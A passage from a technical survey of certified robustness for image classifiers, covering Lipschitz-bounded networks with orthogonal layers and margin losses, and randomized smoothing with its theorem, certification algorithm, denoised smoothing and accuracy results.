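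Training matters for the same reason. Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with 100,000 ReLUs when the networks were trained for robustness. But the exact solver in the previous section's comparison of relaxations ran out of time on some MNIST images for networks with only 200 hidden neurons. Those networks were trained normally or on adversarial examples.

Networks with few inputs are easier to verify because a verifier can split the input region itself. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller boxes, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴. This helps explain why verifying controllers such as ACAS Xu is now routine, and why the competition can include image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs.

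Complete verifiers can now settle many instances within minutes for image classifiers with millions of parameters, if the radius is small and the network was trained suitably. Most of these results are for a single fixed radius. Finding the robust radius itself is harder; many of the bisection searches run by Elsaleh and colleagues did not finish, even for a small MNIST network.

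## Networks whose Lipschitz constant gives the radius

A verifier has to repeat its analysis for every input, whereas one run of a Lipschitz-bounded network gives both a prediction and a certified radius. However, the method requires training a new network, because it rarely gives a useful radius for an existing one.

### From the constant to the radius

L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of class scores, F(x), over all inputs instead of a small ball. It is the smallest number for which ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ, with the same norm on both sides.

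Suppose a perturbation δ changes the scores by Δ. The lead of the predicted class y over another class k then changes by Δ_y − Δ_k. For the ℓp norm, Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits this change:

|Δ_y − Δ_k| ≤ 2^(1/q) ‖Δ‖ₚ ≤ 2^(1/q) L ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Class k cannot overtake y while the right-hand side is smaller than the lead. The smallest lead over any class is the margin, so a certified radius is

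r = margin / (2^(1/q) L)

The factor 2^(1/q) is √2 for ℓ2, 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1. If a network with L = 1 gives scores of 7, 4 and 1, the margin is 3 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 3/√2, or about 2.12. The smallest change to the scores that makes the top two tie also has an ℓ2 length of about 2.12, because it lowers the 7 by 1.5 and raises the 4 by 1.5.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the ℓ2 version in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, along with a tighter bound for networks that end in a linear layer. If the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant L′ and the last layer has weight vectors w_y and w_k for classes y and k, then k cannot outscore y unless the input moves an ℓ2 distance of more than (F_y − F_k) / (L′‖w_y − w_k‖₂). With no earlier layers, L′ is 1 and this is the formula for a linear classifier.

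Any upper bound on L gives a valid radius, unlike a sampled estimate such as CLEVER's.

### Why multiplying layer constants usually fails

Computing L exactly is NP-hard for general networks, but computing an upper bound is easy. If one layer amplifies changes by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together amplify them by at most L₁L₂. In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The constant of ReLU is 1.

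The two-neuron network has margin g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its first-layer weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and spectral norm √2, and its output weights (−1, −1) also have norm √2. The margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √2 × √2 = 2. This bound applies directly to the margin, so the extra factor of √2 is unnecessary. At the origin the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2, which equals the robust radius.

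The bound is exact because the first weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so this matrix stretches every input change by √2, including the one it maps to the direction the next layer amplifies most. Here the output weights respond most to equal changes in both neurons, and moving the input along (1, 0) changes both equally. Both neurons are active along that path, so the margin falls at the maximum rate of 2 until it reaches zero.

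Ordinary weight matrices stretch vectors much more in some directions than in others. Suppose one linear layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layer constants is 100, and after five such pairs it is 10 billion.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The product of the layer constants was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while DeepFool's adversarial examples were at a median distance of 0.97.

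### Layers that preserve length

The usual solution is to give every layer a constant of 1, so the product is 1 at any depth. This does not exclude any classifier with a finite constant. Dividing all the scores by 10 divides both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST*.

Even when a network's Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at most 1, its true constant may be far below 1 if each layer shrinks most directions, and the margins will then be small. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices.

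The activation function also matters. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both layers then have a norm of √2. Scaling each layer down to a norm of 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin. MaxMin, a common replacement for ReLU, takes neurons in pairs and returns the larger value followed by the smaller. It maps (x, −x)/√2 to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of (1, −1)/√2 turn this into |x|. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also avoids the loss of margin with ReLU, since x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

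Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the weight matrices orthogonal or nearly so: a penalty during training, a formula that produces only such matrices, and an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

### A penalty on the weights

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, added a term to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

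The norm here is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, which means W preserves lengths. With suitable step sizes, each step of gradient descent on the penalty alone changes every stretching factor σ of the matrix to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

In practice, training applies only a few such steps after each update, while the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality. The matrices end up only close to orthogonal, and the errors compound across layers. If each of thirty layers has a norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 4.3, which would cut the certified radius to less than a quarter of its value with exactly orthogonal matrices.

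Tsuzuku and colleagues tested the penalty on a 16-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers. Under an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the Parseval network's accuracy was 18%, compared with 21% for ordinary training with weight decay. This was partly because the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature, cancelled the restriction on the weights. The researchers' own method, which accounts for those layers and also enlarges the margin, reached 55%, although accuracy on unmodified images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%.

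### Formulas that always give an orthogonal matrix

A parameterization lets gradient descent adjust a free matrix θ and computes the layer's weights from it using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Two common formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. The Cayley transform is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

If A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53°. The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, turns the same A into a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29°. An implementation has to cut the series off, so the layer's Lipschitz constant may be slightly above 1.

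Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid such approximations. Their BRO layer uses a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns. W subtracts this projection from the vector twice, which reverses the part in that space and leaves the rest unchanged, so W is a reflection. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged. Fewer columns make VᵀV smaller and faster to invert. A square V would be useless because W would equal −I regardless of training.

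One BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, since W is always symmetric, but several in a row can combine reflections into rotations.

Convolutions need an extra step, because making the kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The BRO layer applies its formula to each matrix and transforms the result back.

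The choice of formula seems to have a fairly small effect on certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues put seven types of layer into the same architecture, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO scored highest, but some of the other types needed so much memory that they had to use fewer layers. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library of such layers, reports that they slow training by only about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet-scale benchmarks.

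### Moving only among orthogonal matrices

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, store the orthogonal matrix itself and change the optimiser so that every update keeps it orthogonal. An update has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Keep only the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, which is S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2. The rest would change lengths.
3. Replace W with W exp(−ηS), where η is the learning rate.

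Suppose W is the identity, η is 0.01 and G has the rows (2, 1) and (−3, 4). An ordinary step would give a matrix with the rows (0.98, −0.01) and (0.03, 0.96), which shrinks most vectors. S has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so the new update instead rotates W by 0.02 radians and preserves all lengths.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, so Hu and colleagues use only the first few terms of its power series. Two to four terms after I are usually enough because large networks need small learning rates. In this example, stopping after the squared term lengthens vectors by about two parts in 100 million. To keep these errors from accumulating, the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

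The average of two orthogonal matrices has a norm of at most 1 but is generally not orthogonal. This matters when a server averages networks trained by different clients.

This kind of optimiser works on matrices, not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a wrap-around convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and change its sign. LipNeXt therefore rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in various directions, and rotates them back. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation function. Without the shifts, accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

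The simpler operations allow much larger networks. A LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on one eight-processor machine. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes the radius easy to compute, but the training loss also has to reward large margins for the radius to be large. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where L is the Lipschitz constant and c is the radius they wanted. Suppose L = 1, c = 0.5, the correct class scores 3 and the runner-up scores 2.5. The runner-up's score rises to 3.21, which is above 3, so the image counts as misclassified in the loss until its certified radius reaches 0.5.

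On the small convolutional network from their earlier measurement, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which was larger than the median distance at which DeepFool had fooled the original network. The bound also became much tighter, since the product of the layer constants was now 1.42 times the steepest gradient found.

The loss cannot enlarge every radius at once, because the robust radii of two images with different predicted labels can add up to at most the distance between the images. If c is very large, the best solution is a useless constant function.

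Lai and colleagues therefore reduce the loss for images that already have a comfortable margin, so that training can concentrate on the others. Their logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p)^β log p

where p is the probability the network gives the correct class after the loss has subtracted a fixed offset from that class's score and divided all the scores by a temperature T. With β = 2, for example, the extra factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.9. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.275 with a loss that simply rewards margin, and 0.284 with logit annealing.

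The temperature T controls a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Dividing the scores by T in the loss has the same effect as dividing L by T, so a high temperature pushes the network towards smoother functions with larger radii and lower accuracy. The temperature has this effect only during training, because rescaling the scores of a trained network doesn't change any radius.

Chiron and colleagues choose L to calibrate the network, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. After each pass through the data, they find the temperature that would best correct the network's confidence on held-out images, and divide L by it. This removes a setting that researchers otherwise tune by hand. But users who need a specific radius still have to adjust the offset, because a calibrated network is not necessarily the best one for that radius.

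### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares the best versions of BRONet and LipNeXt. All radii are in ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Trained with extra generated images | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
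| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

LipNeXt appears to have the best published results for deterministic ℓ2 certificates as of December 2026. Part of the improvement comes from its design. When trained without generated images, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 45.9% of CIFAR-10 at 108/255, compared with 42.5% for a BRONet of similar size. Much of the rest comes from size, which helps most at small radii. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated images, raised accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images by 4.5 percentage points but raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.9 points.

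On ImageNet, LipNeXt beats BRONet by half a percentage point in certified accuracy at radius 36/255, but it has 23 times as many parameters. Training on generated images might widen the lead, since it improved BRONet's result by about 3 points. But each additional image helps less as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

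Certifying larger radii on ImageNet remains difficult. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for an ℓ2 radius of 1. It certified 22.4% of images, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network, and labelled 41.0% of unmodified images correctly. Cohen and colleagues' majority-vote classifier had already certified 37% at this radius in 2019, but its certificates hold only with high probability, and each requires thousands of runs of the network.

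Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built Lipschitz-bounded networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They computed certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing. All these Lipschitz-based certificates assume exact arithmetic, and Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding errors can make them false.

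### Distance neurons for ℓ∞

Networks built for ℓ2 give weak ℓ∞ certificates. On CIFAR-10, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table. The ℓ∞-distance networks that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 replace the usual weighted sum with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the largest difference between x and w cannot change by more than ε. Each neuron therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A whole layer also has a constant of 1, however many neurons it has, because the ℓ∞ norm of the change in its output is just the largest change in any one neuron. This fails for ℓ2, where the changes in many neurons add up. With L = 1, the certified ℓ∞ radius is half the margin.

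These neurons are hard to train because only the input coordinate farthest from its weight affects the output, so all the other weights get zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues began training with a smoother approximation of the distance. With a small ordinary network on top, they certified 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255, slightly above the previous record of 33.4%.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

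Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, do not fit this approach because of their attention layers. An attention layer replaces each vector in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that no finite constant limits how fast the layer's output can change (*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, 2020).

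Three tokens with one number each show the problem. Let their values be t, s and −s, with the weights in the first token's average proportional to exp(t·t), exp(t·s) and exp(−t·s). At t = 0 all three weights are equal and the average is 0. A small increase in t shifts weight from −s to s, and the average changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The rate has no upper limit because s can be as large as we like.

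Limiting the range of the tokens gives a finite constant, but the constant grows with the range. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that distant tokens get little weight. Their version has a finite constant if it uses the same weight matrix for both tokens in each comparison, but their ℓ2 bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly in proportion to √N log N.

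Later designs change more of the architecture. LipsFormer (2023) compares tokens by the angle between them and replaces the usual normalisation and residual connections. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention from steps of gradient descent, which have a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the step size suits the range of the inputs.

According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and Lipschitz limits in transformers have so far been more useful for stabilising training than for certification. The small vision transformers in the verification competition did not need a global Lipschitz constant, because bound propagation covers only a small region around each input. LipNeXt borrows part of its overall design from transformers but replaces attention with shifts.

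## Randomized smoothing: the theorem and the procedure

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture, including transformers. A small perturbation changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote shares by much. The winning class's lead then gives an ℓ2 radius within which the prediction is certified not to change.

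### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base network here. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η changes each coordinate independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most common class, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

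R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The theorem makes no assumptions about f, and the number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula. The input can be any list of numbers, so one can add the noise to a model's parameters instead of an image.

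The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

To prove the theorem, we look for the base network that would make the certificate fail at the smallest perturbation. Fix a perturbation δ and consider two distributions of noisy inputs, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. We know only that f assigns class A to at least a share pA of the first distribution, and we want to find the smallest share of the second that it could assign to A.

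To make it as small as possible, f should assign A to points that are common in the first cloud but rare in the second. The density of the second cloud at a point z, divided by that of the first, is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore assigns A to every point up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and another class to every point beyond it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, shows that no other choice is worse. Any other region with the same share of the first cloud must replace some low-ratio points with higher-ratio ones, which increases its share of the second cloud.

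For the half-space to contain a share pA of the first cloud, its boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces A's share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With two classes, A wins as long as its smallest possible share is above one half, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example with pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, A keeps at least 61% of the vote after a perturbation of 0.5, and the guarantee falls to 50% at 0.64. With more classes, the same argument shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as its smallest possible share is above this upper bound, which gives the formula for R.

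Two groups, one of them Salman and colleagues, later published a more general result that links smoothing to Lipschitz-bounded networks. If p(x) is the probability of any one class under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference between two classes on this scale can therefore change by at most 2/σ per unit of perturbation, and dividing the top class's lead by 2/σ gives R again. Smoothing thus provides a known Lipschitz bound without restricting the network's weights.

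### The certificate does not cover the base network

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how the base network f and the smoothed classifier g can differ. The base network predicts A at the origin, with a robust radius of 0.5. With noise of σ = 0.5, it returns A about 78.8% of the time, so the certified radius of the smoothed classifier is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.788), or about 0.40. The smoothed classifier's actual robust radius is about 0.42, which is smaller than the base network's because smoothing moves the decision boundary. At (0.45, 0), the base network returns A and the smoothed classifier returns B.

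The base network f can also be much less robust than the smoothed network g. If we changed f to return B in a tiny region next to the origin, the vote and the certificate for g would hardly change, but the robust radius of f would drop almost to zero. The user therefore has to deploy g itself.

### How tight the radius is

Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from σ, pA and pB alone. For every perturbation longer than R, the half-spaces from the proof define a base network that has the same probabilities at x but whose smoothed version changes its answer. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about f.

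If the base network is a linear classifier with two classes, R is also the exact robust radius, and smoothing changes none of the classifier's predictions. The linear example in the first section had an input at distance 1 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, pA is Φ(2), or 0.977, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With σ = 1, pA falls to 0.841, but the radius is still 1.

For other networks the radius can be much too small. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input, in which f returns class 2 between −t and t and class 1 everywhere else. With t = 0.613 and σ = 1, class 1 gets 54% of the vote at zero, and the certified radius there is 0.1. Class 2's share of the vote is highest at zero, so class 1 wins everywhere and the true robust radius is infinite, but the value of pA at zero is not enough to show this.

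### From differential privacy to the exact bound

The first certificates of this kind came from research on privacy. A randomised computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record hardly changes the probabilities of its outputs. Each probability may grow by at most a factor e^β, plus a small constant γ. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer and averages the class scores over many runs.

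A perturbation of the permitted size can then divide the top class's average score by about e^β and multiply another's by about e^β. The prediction therefore cannot change if

top score > e^(2β) × (highest other score) + (1 + e^β) γ

Lecuyer and colleagues used this to certify an ImageNet network for the first time. They trained a small noisy autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The combination had a certified accuracy of about 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and lost 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

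The bound was valid but loose. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives a radius of about 0.39σ, less than a third of the 1.28σ from the Gaussian theorem. Another group improved it using information theory before Cohen and colleagues found the exact value.

### The certification algorithm

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x, usually 100, and pick the most common class as the candidate.
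2. Run f on a large number n of fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The two samples must be separate because a class that gets too many votes by chance is more likely to be chosen, and reusing those votes to estimate its share would give an overestimate. If the first sample leads to the wrong choice of class, the procedure usually just abstains, because that class's share of the second sample tends to be below one half.

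The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution. Its lower bound is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability α. If the network assigns the candidate class to about 90,300 of 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.90, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is again 0.64.

The last step needs no separate estimate of pB, because the runner-up's probability can't be more than 1 − pA. Substituting 1 − pA for pB in the theorem gives the one-sided radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the votes that don't go to A usually go to a single class, so this substitution usually reduces the radius only slightly. The reduction is large when the other votes are spread out. With pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the one-sided formula gives only 0.25σ. The one-sided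 version is still the standard baseline in 2026, for example in *RRISE*.

Cohen and colleagues add the noise before standardising the pixels, so their radii are in ordinary pixel units.

### Sample size limits the radius

A finite sample can never prove that pA is 1. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which limits the radius however robust the smoothed classifier is. For α = 0.001, the limits are:

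| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.5σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ | 1.91 |

Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 copies. The limit on the radius is why certified accuracy suddenly drops to zero in published results. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5 but none at 2.0, just above the limit of 1.91.

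### What a failure probability of 0.001 means

With α = 0.001, the average number of false certificates over 10,000 inputs is at most ten. It is probably well below ten, because overestimating pA produces a false certificate only if the smoothed classifier also changes its answer within the stated radius. But α alone can't rule out errors, since at least one false certificate would be almost certain if each input had exactly a 0.001 probability of receiving one.

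A user who needs a 99.9% probability that all 10,000 certificates are correct can set α to one ten-millionth for each input. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Rerunning the algorithm on an input and keeping the largest radius weakens the guarantee, because each run adds another chance of error. Ten runs at α = 0.001 raise the limit on the failure probability to about 1%.

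False certificates can also inflate certified accuracy over a test set. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that gives a lower bound on the true value. At 99.9% confidence, it lowers a measured accuracy of 60% on 10,000 images to 59.8%, and 49% on 500 images to 48%. They left the correction out of their main results because it is small.

### Predicting without certifying

A user who needs only a prediction can run far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm compares the votes for the top two classes and abstains if the lead could easily be due to chance. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and votes for only two classes, it returns the leading class only if that class gets at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image and gave the correct label for 65% of images. The algorithm abstained on 12%, compared with 1% with 10,000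 copies.

The certificate does not prevent an attacker from making the system abstain. In the example with a certified radius of 0.64, a perturbation of 0.6 could reduce the top class's share to 53%. The smoothed classifier's answer would not change, as certified, but a vote among 100 copies would rarely have a clear enough winner, so the system would usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which the top class's lead stays above a chosen size.

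### Training the base network for noise

The theorem holds for any base network, but the radius is large only if the network classifies noisy images consistently, which ordinary networks don't do. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), smoothing a standard ImageNet network gave a certified accuracy of only 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues also found in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) that certified accuracy drops sharply without training on noise.

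Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. trained their classifiers with noise augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image. Minimising the usual cross-entropy loss on these images approximately maximises the probability of the correct class under noise. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, Cohen et al. reached a certified accuracy of 49%, compared with 16% for PixelDP, the method of Lecuyer et al.

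Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. They searched for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier, averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of each input, and trained the base network on noisy versions of the perturbed inputs. This raised the figure to 56%.

MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, needs no attack because its loss contains the certified radius. A vote count changes in whole numbers and gives no useful gradient, so MACER averages the network's class probabilities instead. For each image that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, the loss adds a penalty if the radius is below a target. MACER reached 57% and took 39% less training time on ImageNet than adversarial training.

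### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing keeps an existing classifier and places a denoiser in front of it. The base network is then the two together:

f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η))

The certificate holds even if the denoiser is inaccurate or not robust, because the theorem allows any f. A poor denoiser only reduces the radius. In *Denoised Smoothing*, a specially trained denoiser raised the 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the classifier's internals. The second version also worked with commercial image-recognition services, which return only outputs.

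Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing models for both parts. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to recover images from different amounts of noise. At training step t, the model sees

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. (It has nothing to do with the failure probability α.) To match smoothing noise of size σ, one chooses the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. The diffusion model's pixels run from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1. The matching step therefore has α_t = 0.5, and the image is multiplied by about 0.71.

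Diffusion models normally generate an image over many steps, adding a little noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues ran the model only once per noisy copy, which was faster and gave better accuracy. The single step produces a blurry but mostly faithful image, whereas the full process adds sharp details that may belong to another class. A sampler that adds no new noise did better than a single step, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

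Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. When CIFAR-10 images had noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on the output of a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate on the output of one trained over the full range.

### Certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers

The table shows the certified accuracies that Carlini and colleagues collected. Each entry uses the best of the noise levels tested for that radius, so one row can combine several smoothed classifiers.

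| Base network | ImageNet at 0.5 | at 1.5 | at 3.0 | CIFAR-10 at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 49% | 29% | 12% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 56% | 37% | 20% | 67.4% | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| MACER | 57% | 31% | 14% | 71% | 59% | 38% |
| Specially trained denoiser | 33% | 6% | not reported | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| Existing diffusion model and classifier | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
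| The same, with the classifier fine-tuned | not reported | not reported | not reported | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Diffusion models helped most at small radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, the diffusion model reached a certified accuracy of 13.1%, while the best earlier method, which is not in the table, reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models invent content when they denoise very noisy images.

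Part of the improvement comes from the classifiers, which were large transformers trained on extra data. With extra data, Salman and colleagues' method reached 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, slightly above the 63.0% for the diffusion model with an existing classifier. When Carlini and colleagues used a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, the figure fell to 55.7%. Fine-tuning that classifier on denoised images, still without extra data, raised the figure to 63.8%. The best earlier result without extra data was 60.4%, so the denoiser accounts for some of the gain on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues did not run the same comparison on ImageNet, where the gain was larger.

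The 71.1% was the best published result at that radius in 2022. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports a more recent figure for plain smoothing, using a ResNet, σ = 0.5 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. At a radius of 0.14, smoothing certified the predictions for 70.1% of ImageNet images. The certified accuracy was 56.1%, because it counts only certified predictions that are also correct.

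Both results are well above those of LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-bounded network from the previous section. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 54.3%, more than twice LipNeXt's. But they ran both their models 10,000 times for each certificate, while LipNeXt needs only one run.

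## Randomized smoothing: noise level, cost and limits

Smoothed classifiers have the best certified accuracy with a low noise level σ at small radii and with a higher σ at large radii.

### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed vote share pA, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) grows in proportion to the noise level σ. But more noise hides more of the image, so the base network makes more mistakes and pA falls. With little noise, the number of noisy copies limits the radius, since the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 copies is 3.2σ.

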